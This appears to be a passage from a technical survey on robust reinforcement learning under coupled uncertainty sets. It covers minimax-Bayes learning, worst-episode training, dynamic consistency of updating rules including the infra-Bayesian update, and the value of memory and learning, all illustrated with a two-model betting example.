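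Lien and colleagues' own method shows that reformulating the problem can remove the coupling. It replaces each next state with the lowest-valued state nearby, instead of changing the simulator's parameters, and then blends this worst case with the unperturbed dynamics. The choice of neighbour for one state does not restrict the choice for another, so the uncertainty set has an r-rectangular structure, with each unperturbed next state as a factor. They present the method as a new approach to domain randomization, but a shared mass or friction no longer links the states.

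They also prove that, for a given policy, some blend of the unperturbed and worst-case kernels has the same return as an average over their uncertainty set. The matching blend can differ between policies, so a single blend may not be able to replace the average when the agent compares them. In the two-model example, a blend with weight 0.17 on A matches the safe policy's average of 0.20, but only the pure models match the betting policy's average of 0.10.

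### The least favourable distribution

Uniform randomization picks the wrong policy in the two-model example, but another distribution would pick the right one. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove a general result that connects training distributions to the best worst-case return over a finite set of models. Their proof covers finitely many states and actions, fixed-length episodes, and policies that may randomize and use memory.

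Let β be a distribution over the models P₁, …, Pₙ, and let βᵢ be the weight on Pᵢ. The Bayes-optimal return under β is the highest average return that any policy can achieve:

B(β) = max over π of Σᵢ βᵢ R(π, Pᵢ)

For a fixed policy, the average Σᵢ βᵢ R(π, Pᵢ) is lowest when all the weight is on that policy's worst model. Its worst-case return is therefore also its lowest average return over all distributions, so

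max over π of minᵢ R(π, Pᵢ) = max over π of min over β of Σᵢ βᵢ R(π, Pᵢ)

The remaining step is to swap the maximum and the minimum. There are only finitely many deterministic policies with memory, and a randomizing policy is equivalent to drawing one of them at the start and following it. The average return is linear in the probabilities of that draw and also linear in β. The standard minimax theorem for finite games then allows the swap:

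max over π of minᵢ R(π, Pᵢ) = min over β of B(β)

The best worst-case return equals the lowest Bayes-optimal return over all training distributions. A distribution that attains this minimum is called least favourable. The proof assumes an agent with memory, because an agent that draws a deterministic policy at the start may have to remember which one it drew. The proof does not require rectangularity, because it uses each model's complete return.

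In the two-model example, B is the larger of 0.10 and 0.03 + 0.34w. It reaches its minimum of 0.10, the best worst-case return, at every w from 0 to 7/34.

The result also lets designers bracket the best worst-case return. The Bayes-optimal return under any distribution is an upper bound, and the worst-case return of any policy is a lower bound. Uniform randomization gives an upper bound of 0.20, and testing the resulting safe policy on both models gives a lower bound of 0.03. The upper bound is reliable only if training has reached the optimum.

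Finding a least favourable distribution does not by itself produce a robust policy. At w = 7/34, betting and playing safe both have an average return of 0.10, so both are Bayes-optimal, but playing safe has a worst-case return of 0.03. Training on this distribution does not favour the bet over playing safe.

A slightly smaller w avoids the problem here, but sometimes no distribution does. Suppose one button wins only in the first model and another button only in the second. The least favourable distribution gives the models equal weight, and every policy then wins half the time on average. But only a fair coin flip between the buttons wins with probability 0.5 in both models, because a policy that always presses the same button never wins in one of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the robust policy may have to mix several policies that are all optimal under the worst distribution.

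The paper leaves open whether the result extends to some infinite families of models and distributions. This matters in robotics, where masses and friction coefficients vary continuously.

### Minimax-Bayes learning and regret

Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning searches for the training distribution and the policy together. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) adapts methods from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Kleine Buening and colleagues use two newer methods. The first draws models from the current distribution, then takes one gradient step to improve the policy and another to shift weight toward the models where the policy does badly. The second computes the Bayes-optimal policy for one distribution at a time and uses its results to rule out some of the remaining distributions.

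Both methods measure performance by regret, which is the best possible return in a model minus the return of the agent's policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose regret because an unrestricted adversary could pick models in which all rewards are zero, which would give every policy the same worst-case return. Such a model adds no regret because no policy can earn more in it.

Minimizing the largest regret is a different goal from maximizing the worst-case return. The best possible return is 0.37 in model A and 0.10 in model B, which gives:

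| Policy at L | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Bet with probability 7/34 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.044 |

The minimax-regret policy usually plays safe, because always betting has high regret in A. Each regret is the difference between two complete returns in the same model, so rectangularity does not cause this caution.

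Minimax-regret environment design uses the same objective to generate training environments. A second program proposes environments in which the agent's estimated regret is high. The regret has to be estimated, for example by comparing the agent with another trained agent, because the best possible return is seldom known. If each proposed environment stays fixed for an episode, its dynamics remain coupled. Even perfect training would produce the policy in the last row of the table rather than the one with the highest worst-case return.

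Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their methods on small problems. With two randomly generated models and five-step episodes, the minimax policy was a mixture with the same regret in both models. With 16 models, the minimax policy's worst-case regret was much lower than that of the best policy for a uniform distribution. They could only approximate the solution for an infinite set of models with five states, two actions and 1,000-step episodes, but the approximate minimax policy was the most robust of the three policies they compared across six distributions.

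### Training on the worst episodes

Ensemble Policy Optimization (*EPOpt*; Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) maximizes the average return over the worst fraction ε of models, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. Setting ε = 1 gives ordinary domain randomization, and smaller values move the objective toward the worst case. If A and B have equal weights, betting is the better choice for any ε up to 0.5, because the objective then counts only each policy's worse model.

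In each round, the algorithm draws 240 models, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns. Each episode uses the same model throughout, which preserves the coupling. But because the algorithm selects episodes by their returns, it can select one that went badly by chance rather than because of a bad model.

In the two-model example, this defeats the objective. Even the safe policy loses 80 per cent of its episodes, so with ε = 0.1 the 24 selected episodes would almost certainly all be losses, whichever policy the agent followed, and the algorithm would have no basis for favouring either action. For ε above 0.8, the selected episodes would include some wins for the safe policy and fewer or none for betting. No value of ε makes the algorithm favour betting. Averaging several episodes from each model before selecting the worst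 models fixes this, as it does for the ensemble of simulators described earlier.

The problem is probably milder on the simulated robots that Rajeswaran and colleagues used, where the return depends less on chance. They varied Hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and then tested the trained policies on a grid of settings:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
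|---|---|---|---|
| Single most likely model | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Compared with ordinary domain randomization, ε = 0.1 lowered the mean by 5 per cent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile improved much less, so the policy still did badly in some settings. Using a small ε from the start also made learning unstable, because the agent rarely learned from its successes. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first half of training.

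In the ensemble objective of Kim and Sreenath, the best policy depends on the limit on how far the adversary can shift the models' weights, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Starting from equal weights on A and B, betting becomes the best policy only if the adversary can move the weight on A below 7/34, which requires a limit above about 0.18. With a smaller limit, even an algorithm that optimizes the objective perfectly will play safe.

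*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the worst fraction of models, but its algorithm ranks the models again at each state. The algorithm trains a critic that takes the model's parameters as an input. To update the policy at a state, it draws several parameter settings from the uncertainty set, sorts them by the critic's values at that state, and averages the lowest values.

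This sorting breaks the link between states, as does taking a minimum only once the agent is at L. If the uncertainty set at L still contains both models and the algorithm averages the lower half of the values, the agent plays safe. Xie and colleagues' stated objective would instead favour betting, because it ranks the models by their complete returns.

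## Dynamic consistency when the models are coupled

An algorithm that ranks the models again at L trains the agent to play safe, although betting has the better worst-case return from the start. An agent that planned to bet can also switch to playing safe during an episode if it reconsiders when it reaches L. A dynamically consistent agent does not switch, because the plan it judged best at the start is still the one it judges best after each observation. Whether an agent is dynamically consistent depends on how it revises its set of models. The simplest method, model-by-model updating, conditions every model in the set on what the agent has observed and then takes the worst case over the results.

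### The reversal at L

Suppose the agent in the two-model example has planned to bet and arrives at L. It can reach L under both models, so both stay in the set. The bet now loses for certain under A and wins for certain under B, so its worst-case probability of winning is 0. Playing safe wins with probability 0.3 under either model, so the agent drops its plan and plays safe. Randomizing doesn't help, because an agent that bets with probability q wins with probability only 0.3(1 − q) under A.

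The plan already covered what to do at L, but arriving there changes how the models compare. At the start, each model's score covers both branches, so A's score combines a losing bet at L with a sure win at R. Once the agent is at L, the win at R no longer counts, and A becomes the worst model for betting.

The reversal depends on the worst-case objective as well as the coupling. An agent that instead gives A a prior probability of 0.1 and maximizes its expected return also plans to bet, because betting is worth 0.10 and playing safe 0.064. At L, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.5. The bet is then worth 0.5 and the safe action 0.3, so the agent keeps to its plan. An agent that maximizes expected return and updates by Bayes' rule always does so.

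If the worst-case agent always switches at L, its worst-case return falls to 0.03, the same as if it had planned to play safe. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that information can have negative value without dynamic consistency. Here, an agent that had to choose its action before learning whether it had reached L would bet and guarantee 0.10, so being able to choose later lowers its worst-case return by 0.07. An agent that foresaw its own switch would give up 0.05 of its return to commit to the bet in advance.

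### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

Economists know this problem from the theory of ambiguity, which studies decisions where the probabilities are unknown. In the standard "multiple-priors" model, the decision maker has a set of priors and values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. A prior here is a probability distribution over entire sequences of events, so a policy and a transition kernel together determine a prior.

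Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, asked when such a decision maker is dynamically consistent. They describe events as a tree in which each branch is a possible observation. At any point in the tree, a prior splits into a distribution over the next observation and a continuation for each possible observation. They call a set of priors rectangular if recombining these pieces always gives a prior in the set, even when the next-step distribution and each continuation come from different priors.

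Their theorem assumes that at every point in the tree, the decision maker takes a worst case over some set of priors and ignores branches that can no longer occur. (Economists call the second assumption consequentialism.) The theorem also assumes that every prior gives every event positive probability and that preferences meet some standard conditions. Under these assumptions, the decision maker is dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and updating is model by model.

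Rectangularity implies dynamic consistency because the value of a plan at any point then depends only on its values at the next points, through the same recursion as a worst-case Bellman backup for a fixed policy. A plan that is better after every possible observation is therefore better beforehand. If the set of priors is not rectangular, the minimum at the start must use one prior for all branches, while the later minimum on each branch can use a different one, as the backup does in the two-model example.

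Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity applies to histories, whereas the product sets defined earlier apply to states. If a process returns to a state, their condition lets the probabilities differ on the second visit, which corresponds to an adversary that chooses again at each step. On closed (s,a)-rectangular sets, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan whether or not the adversary can change its choice between visits, because the greedy policy is optimal from every state in both cases.

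The theorem requires consistency for every pair of plans the agent might compare, so a coupled set can allow consistent choices in a particular decision. With the set {C, D} from earlier, where good outcomes at L and R go together, the agent plans to play safe and still prefers to play safe at L.

Epstein and Schneider illustrate the conflict with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion, and the decision maker assumes that the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. One bet pays 1 if the ball is red or green, and the other pays 1 if it is blue or green. Before choosing, the decision maker learns whether the ball is green. The worst-case values of the two bets are:

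| | Red or green | Blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| After learning that the ball is not green | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| At the start, over the rectangular extension | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The second bet is better at the start because it is known to win on exactly 60 of the 90 balls. Once we learn that the ball isn't green, both bets have lost the same chance of winning, but the first bet is now better. The green balls had offset the uncertainty about blue, just as R offsets the uncertainty about the bet at L.

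Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would be rectangular, because the probability of red is known and only the split between blue and green is uncertain. To tell whether a set of probabilities will cause reversals, we therefore need to know what the agent observes and when.

The problem also arises for agents that don't take a strict minimum. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found a similar condition for another well-known model of choice under ambiguity.

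### One policy for every starting point

In robust decision processes, Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it has the best worst-case return for every starting distribution. This property matters for dynamic consistency because an agent that updates model by model solves the problem again from each state it reaches, keeping every kernel except those under which its observations were impossible.

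Grand-Clément proves that for compact convex uncertainty sets with at least two states and two actions, a uniformly optimal policy exists for every reward function and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. In a companion theorem for policies that never randomize, the condition is that the convex hull of the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

An example with two states and one unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1, shows what goes wrong on a coupled set. Only the first step's reward counts. In the first state, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In the second state, the agent can take a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1 or decline it for 0. An agent that knows it is starting in the second state declines, because the gamble's expected reward could be −1. If the agent must choose a policy before learning where it starts, and the two states are equally likely,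 the best policy takes the gamble half the time. Its expected reward is 0.25 whether p is 0 or 1, while always declining has an expected reward of 0 if p is 1. Gambling helps because its expected reward rises with p, which offsets the fall in the first state's reward.

Suppose the agent makes its plan before it learns its starting state. It plans to gamble half the time in the second state, but when it learns that it has started there, it declines to gamble. Memory can't prevent this, because the agent has no history yet when it makes its only decision that matters. The proof of the general theorem uses the same kind of conflict, between a random start and a start in a known state.

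Grand-Clément shows that, for any uncertainty set, a single policy with memory can be best from every known starting state. The policy remembers where the episode began and follows the best plan for that state. In the two-model example, it bets at L if the episode began at the usual start and plays safe if the episode began at L. The agent faces the same future in both cases, but the right action differs because in the first case the agent could have landed in R.

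### Enlarging the set or committing to the plan

Epstein and Schneider restore consistency by replacing the original set with its rectangular extension. They distinguish the probability laws that a decision maker considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences, which can be larger because it also reflects reasoning by backward induction. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* similarly concludes that an agent whose information comes as a set of probabilities may have to adopt priors outside that set to be dynamically consistent.

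However, the agent may become consistent by adopting a worse plan. In the two-model example, it plays safe from the start, which guarantees it 0.03. In the urn example, it chooses "red or green" from the start (last row of the table), contrary to the ranking that Epstein and Schneider find intuitive. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

They think the extension is natural in other cases. One of their examples is a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step, where the probability of moving up lies in a fixed interval but may differ each time. This set is already rectangular. They also defend the extension for sets that limit a model's total departure from a reference model over all periods, although such sets are not rectangular. They see no counterintuitive behaviour there, but concede that they can't prove there is none. A robot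 arm of unknown weight seems closer to the urn than to the random walk, because the same unknown quantity affects outcomes on every branch.

Another remedy is for the agent to commit to the best plan at the start and carry it out without reevaluating it. This achieves the full 0.10 in the two-model example without changing the set. But something has to enforce the commitment, and Epstein and Schneider study settings where complete commitment is impossible. A committed agent also can't respond to evidence its plan didn't anticipate, so it still bets if it arrives at L and finds that both models are wrong.

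### An update that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and change the update rule. They require only that a plan that was optimal at the start remain optimal after the observation, compared with feasible plans that agree with it on the branches not taken. Their rules apply Bayes' rule to some of the priors and discard the rest. Which priors they keep depends on the plan and the available alternatives.

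Adding all mixtures of A and B to the set in the two-model example leaves the worst case of each plan unchanged. Once the agent reaches L, betting is at least as good as playing safe under any mixture whose updated probability of A is at most 0.7. The most cautious of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules keeps exactly these mixtures. The bet then has a worst-case value of 0.3, the same as the safe action, so the agent has no reason to leave its plan. A rule that kept only mixtures with a probability of at most 0.5 would give the bet a worst-case value of 0.5, making it strictly better than the safe action.

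Both rules discard model A itself, although A made arrival at L nine times as likely as B did. Maximum-likelihood updating, an older rule, keeps only the priors under which the observation was most likely, so it would keep A and make the agent play safe.

The same observation can lead to sets of beliefs that don't overlap, depending on the initial plan. Hanany and Klibanoff use an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow, with the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12. The decision maker learns that the ball is not yellow and then chooses between black, red and a hedge that pays 19/36 on either colour. If yellow pays nothing, the best initial plan is to bet on black, and to stick with it the decision maker must believe that the probability of black is at least 19/36. If yellow pays 1 whatever the choice, the best initial plan is to bet on red, and to stick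 with it the decision maker must believe that the probability of black is at most 17/36. The beliefs differ because of the payoff on yellow, even though the decision maker already knows that yellow was not drawn.

This makes the updated set hard to interpret as a description of the world. Hanany and Klibanoff accept that this kind of consistency can be seen as a form of rationalization, since the updated preferences support a plan the decision maker has already made. But they prove that no update rule that produces worst-case preferences can preserve the whole ranking of plans, or guarantee that a plan that was strictly better than the alternatives is still strictly better after the update.

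A strict preference can disappear after updating. Suppose the decision maker can mix two bets in any proportion. The first pays 1 on black, 2 on red and 1 on yellow, and the second pays 3 on black, nothing on red and 1 on yellow. The even mixture pays 2 on black and 1 on each of the other colours. Its expected payoff is 4/3 whatever the share of red balls, and every other mixture has a lower worst-case expected payoff. Now suppose the ball is not yellow. The even mixture and its close neighbours all pay more on black than on red, so their worst case is the lowest probability of black in the updated set. If this probability is above one half, the decision maker gains by shifting toward the second bet, and if it is below one half, by shifting toward the first. The even mixture remains optimal only if this probability is exactly one half, and then its neighbours are just as good.

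### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they explain that they could not find a good update rule for a plain set of environments, so they had to generalize. Their first requirement for the update rule was dynamic consistency.

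Their solution attaches two numbers to each model. The first, λ, is the probability that the model gave to the observations so far. The second, b, is the expected return that the model assigns to the branches not taken. If a continuation is worth u under the model, its score is

λu + b

and the agent maximizes the lowest score over the models. When the agent reaches L, model A has λ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, because the agent would have reached R with probability 0.1 and won there. Model B has λ = 0.1 and b = 0, because R is a sure loss.

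| | Score at L | Bet | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9u + 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Model B | 0.1u | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Lower score | | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The agent compared these same returns at the start, so the best plan cannot change. Model-by-model updating amounts to setting λ to 1 and b to 0 for every model, which discards the observation's probability under each model and the return expected under that model had the observation been different.

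The full rule then rescales the scores so that the worst continuation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Here it divides them by 0.1, giving 9u + 1 for A and u for B. Since u is never more than 1, A can no longer be the worst model. The agent therefore bets as if only B mattered, even though reaching L was evidence for A. It can ignore A because the win at R already contributes as much under A as any action at L could achieve under B.

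This update keeps every model and does not select beliefs to support the plan, but it has drawbacks. The agent must store two numbers for each model, which is easy for a short list and harder for a continuous range of masses and frictions. Finding the lowest score over a large coupled set is no easier than before. The value of b can also depend on the agent's plan. The agent has no choice to make at R in this example, but if it did, it would need to know what it would have done there to decide what to do at L. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the update makes present choices depend on branches that can no longer occur, so it violates one of the assumptions of Epstein and Schneider's theorem.

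Not all infra-Bayesian hypotheses involve coupling. A supra-MDP is a decision process that assigns each state and action a set of next-state distributions, from which nature can choose afresh at every step. It is (s,a)-rectangular by construction, so a worst-case backup solves it. A general hypothesis can be any set of environments, including one that contains only A and B. Making the environment's identity part of the state turns such a set into a supra-MDP with hidden states. The dynamics are then rectangular, but the agent can't observe which environment it is in.

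### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It works on problems without states, such as bandit problems. At each step it evaluates a list of candidate policies, follows the one with the highest worst-case score, and applies the infra-Bayesian update to the result. The update never adds extreme points to the set of models, so a finite list of models remains finite.

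In one experiment, the uncertainty set is rectangular because an unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step, and neither arm's probability restricts the other's. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. Its worst-case regret is lower than that of Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the allowed range. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the advantage depends on which Bayesian agent they use for comparison.

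Their "trap bandit" does have coupling. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each run takes place in a world that is either safe or risky throughout. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds but uses an ordinary prior for which arm is better. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

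| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior.

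These results show the benefits and drawbacks of caution, but they do not test dynamic consistency. The Bayesian agents are dynamically consistent too, so the relevant comparison would be with a worst-case agent that updates model by model. A good test would also need decisions that depend on earlier transitions, as the bet at L does. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decision processes to future work.

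### Frozen networks and agents that replan

Most of the deep methods described so far produce a policy network whose weights are fixed after training. The network maps observations to actions without comparing betting with playing safe at L, so if it bets at L when training ends, it will bet whenever it gets there. Fixing the weights therefore commits the agent to its plan without an update rule.

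For such an agent, the reversal can only happen during training. The worst-case Bellman backup computes the value of L as if the agent would choose again on reaching L, with both models still possible and R ignored. It therefore finds the plan of an agent that updates each model separately and anticipates its own later choices. Freezing the resulting network preserves the safe action.

An agent that plans while it acts is more exposed. Many robot controllers repeatedly search for the best sequence of actions from the current state, carry out the first action, and search again. Suppose that the search evaluates each continuation under A throughout and then under B throughout, and takes the lower value. This respects the coupling for the rest of the episode, but the search begins at L, so it still finds that playing safe is better. A planner can avoid the reversal by keeping infra-Bayesian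 accounts. Its score for a continuation under model i would be

λᵢ × (reward so far + future return under model i) + bᵢ

The reward so far has to be included because each model multiplies it by a different λ. An ordinary planner can ignore past rewards, since they add the same amount to every option.

Agents that keep training after deployment fall in between. If each update compares complete episodes from the usual start, the agent has no reason to stop betting. If training also starts new episodes from states the agent has reached, including L, a worst-case objective for the episodes that start at L favours playing safe. A single memoryless policy can't satisfy both objectives, so its behaviour at L will depend on how they are weighted.

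A frozen network follows its plan at L, but this is no evidence that the plan was good or that the agent can represent coupling. A printed table with "bet" in the row for L would also follow its plan, and so would a network that always plays safe. Strictly speaking, a frozen network does not meet the definition of dynamic consistency, because it does not judge any plan at L. Its return depends on which plan training gave it.

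But an agent that follows a plan can behave differently from one that derives it again, and the difference is testable. Suppose some episodes begin at L and cannot reach R. Playing safe now guarantees 0.3, while betting guarantees nothing.

| Agent | At L after the usual start | Episode begins at L |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen memoryless network, trained to bet | Bet | Bet |
| Replans with model-by-model updating | Safe | Safe |
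| Replans with the infra-Bayesian update | Bet | Safe |

Only the infra-Bayesian planner makes the best choice in both cases. When an episode begins at L, the planner has λ = 1 and b = 0 for both models, so its calculation reduces to the ordinary worst case. The frozen network makes no such calculation and keeps betting, because L looks the same in both kinds of episode. More generally, as Grand-Clément notes, a policy that is optimal from one start may choose badly in states it never reaches from that start. A frozen network could match the infra-Bayesian planner's choices if it remembered how the episode began and had trained on both kinds of start.

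## Memory and learning within an episode

Besides recalling how an episode began, an agent can use memory to infer which transition kernel nature has picked. When nature can't choose transition probabilities independently across states or time steps, an observation now is evidence about transitions at later steps or in other states. A policy that depends only on the current state can't use that evidence.

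### One guess, then certainty

In a small example from Grand-Clément, memory nearly doubles the worst-case return. From the starting state, the agent can go left or right. One action always leads to a good state and the other to a bad state. Nature chooses which at the outset, and the agent doesn't know the choice. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, leaving the bad state gives nothing, and both lead back to the start, where the agent chooses again.

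With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always chose correctly would collect 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. The agent's actual return depends on what it does with its first observation:

| Policy | Return if left is good | Return if right is good | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
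| Go left first, then remember | 4.74 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Flip a coin first, then remember | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

The last two policies repeat their first action if it led to the good state and switch if it did not. They need to remember only which action is good. A memoryless policy can do no better than flip a coin at every visit.

The (s,a)-rectangular extension of this set has a value of 0 because it includes a kernel in which both actions lead to the bad state. The (s,a) backup therefore assigns left and right the same value and gives no basis for choosing among the policies in the table. The s backup preserves the link between the two actions, so it yields the coin-flip policy, which has a value of 2.37. It misses the remaining gain, which comes from a link between one visit and the next.

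This set is s-rectangular rather than coupled, since only one state has uncertain dynamics. Memory helps because the set contains just two kernels and nature must keep the one it picked. If nature can choose again at every visit, past observations don't help predict the next one, and Grand-Clément shows that the best policy is to choose the action by coin flip each time. Memory also stops helping if nature can pick intermediate probabilities, because nature can then make each action lead to the good state half the time, and every policy returns 2.37.

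When the coupling is between states, the gain can remain even if intermediate probabilities are allowed. Suppose an agent plays many rounds of equal length. In each round it commits to a red or a black lever, gets up to two tries, and wins if either try works. The red lever works with probability p and the black one with probability 1 − p, where p is fixed and can be any value from 0 to 1. The two tries take place in different states, so p couples those states.

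A memoryless policy can guarantee winning only half the rounds, because red never works if p is 0 and black never works if p is 1. An agent that estimates p and settles on the better lever wins at least three quarters of the rounds in the long run. Its worst case is p = ½, where either lever wins with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. On the s-rectangular extension, nature can make the first try succeed with probability ½ and the second always fail, which limits every agent to half the rounds.

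Some benefit can remain even if nature changes its kernel at every step, provided nature has to choose before observing the state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent has to guess between two actions at either the first step or the second. The best policy needs to track only the time step. It uses different odds at the two steps and guarantees 0.3125, while a policy that must use the same odds at both guarantees 0.30.

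An agent rarely needs its whole history. Grand-Clément proves that with discounting, some policy that eventually becomes stationary is arbitrarily close to optimal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps add less than 0.1 to the discounted return, so the agent loses little by ignoring its memory from then on.

### Low regret implies robustness

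The policy that guesses once and then remembers does almost as well as one that knew the kernel from the start. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) prove that such learning is enough for robustness when the objective is long-run average reward and the adversary is fixed. They place no rectangularity condition on the uncertainty set.

Let α(P) be the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve under kernel P. The regret of a policy after T steps is T × α(P) minus the total reward it has collected. Regret is sublinear if regret per step tends to zero. For example, if regret grows like √T, regret per step shrinks like 1/√T.

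Wang and Si prove that a policy whose expected regret is sublinear under every kernel in 𝒫 has the best possible worst-case average reward, and that

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of average reward = min over P in 𝒫 of α(P)

Under each kernel P, the learning policy's average reward tends to α(P), so its worst case is the smallest α(P). (For some infinite sets, this minimum is a limit that no single kernel reaches.) No policy can guarantee more, because even a policy designed for the worst kernel can't exceed α(P) there. The proof doesn't require minimizing state by state, so it still holds when the uncertainty is coupled across states.

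Suppose the two-model example repeats for many rounds under the same model. An agent that knows which model applies can average 0.37 per round under A by playing safe, and 0.10 under B by betting. A learning agent's average approaches the same figure under each model, so its worst-case average approaches 0.10. Betting in every round has the same worst case but also earns only 0.10 under A. In a single round, the agent had to choose between a high worst-case return and low regret, but over many rounds a learning agent can have both.

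The agent may not need to know the uncertainty set. Wang and Si build their policy from an existing learning algorithm whose regret bound holds for a broad class of kernels, whichever of them the designer considers possible. The same policy is then robust-optimal for a coupled set and for its rectangular extension, if the class contains every kernel in both. The extension may have a lower guaranteed value, but using it no longer gives the agent a worse policy.

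### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

The class consists of weakly communicating kernels. Each has a group of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and the agent eventually leaves all other states for good under every stationary policy. The agent can therefore always recover from a mistake.

For sets of such kernels, Wang and Si show that a policy with sublinear regret exists. The theorem requires a bound on expected regret, but existing algorithms have bounds that hold with high probability. They obtain the required bound by running an algorithm in periods that double in length and discarding all earlier data at the start of each period.

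Without weak communication, there may be no such policy. In Wang and Si's counterexample, the agent chooses once between two actions. Under one kernel, the first action leads permanently to a state with reward 1 at every step, and the second leads permanently to a state with reward 0. Under the other kernel, the destinations are swapped. An agent that knew the kernel would average 1. Any other agent chooses wrongly with probability at least ½ under one of the kernels, so its regret under that kernel grows by at least ½ per step. It can guarantee an average of at most ½, although α(P) is 1 for both kernels.

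This is the same guess as in Grand-Clément's example, except that the agent never gets to use what it learns. The same is true in the original two-model example, where the agent has no decisions left once the bet is settled. Similarly, a robot that breaks when it falls can't use what it learns from the fall.

### The price of learning

A long-run average is unaffected by what happens in any finite stretch of time, so a policy that wastes its first million steps can still be optimal. To measure such losses, Wang and Si define the transient value, which compares the total reward a policy collects with what the best guaranteed average would yield over the same time. They show that this value can be arbitrarily bad for a robust-optimal policy. Their example has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. A policy can choose the worse action for longer and longer stretches and remain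 optimal, as long as the share of bad choices tends to zero.

Learning algorithms are less wasteful than that, but they have to keep exploring. With regret of order √T, the average shortfall goes to zero, but the total can keep growing. The theorem is therefore of little use for short episodes or heavy discounting. If γ is 0.9, the first seven steps carry more than half the weight in the discounted return.

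Wang and Si reduce the early losses by first assuming the worst case. Their improved policy starts with the best stationary policy for the kernel with the lowest α(P) and continually tests whether the observed transitions fit that kernel. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the period. The test can have a very low false alarm rate ρ because the expected time to detect a relevant mismatch grows only with log(1/ρ). Wang and Si prove that the total shortfall is then bounded by a constant.

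In the repeated two-model example, the agent would start by assuming model B and betting. If A were the true model, the agent would reach L in about nine rounds out of ten, instead of the one in ten expected under B, so the test would soon reject B and the agent would learn to play safe. However, this approach requires the designer to find the worst kernel, which can be hard for a coupled set.

### Recurrent networks that learn from experience

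These learning algorithms are hand-designed for problems with finitely many states and actions. A neural network can instead acquire a learning procedure through training. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. Meta-training trains the network on many tasks drawn from a distribution and resets its memory before each one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights between tasks, but only the memory changes within a task, so the network can adapt to a task only through its memory. Domain randomization with a recurrent policy is a form of meta-training.

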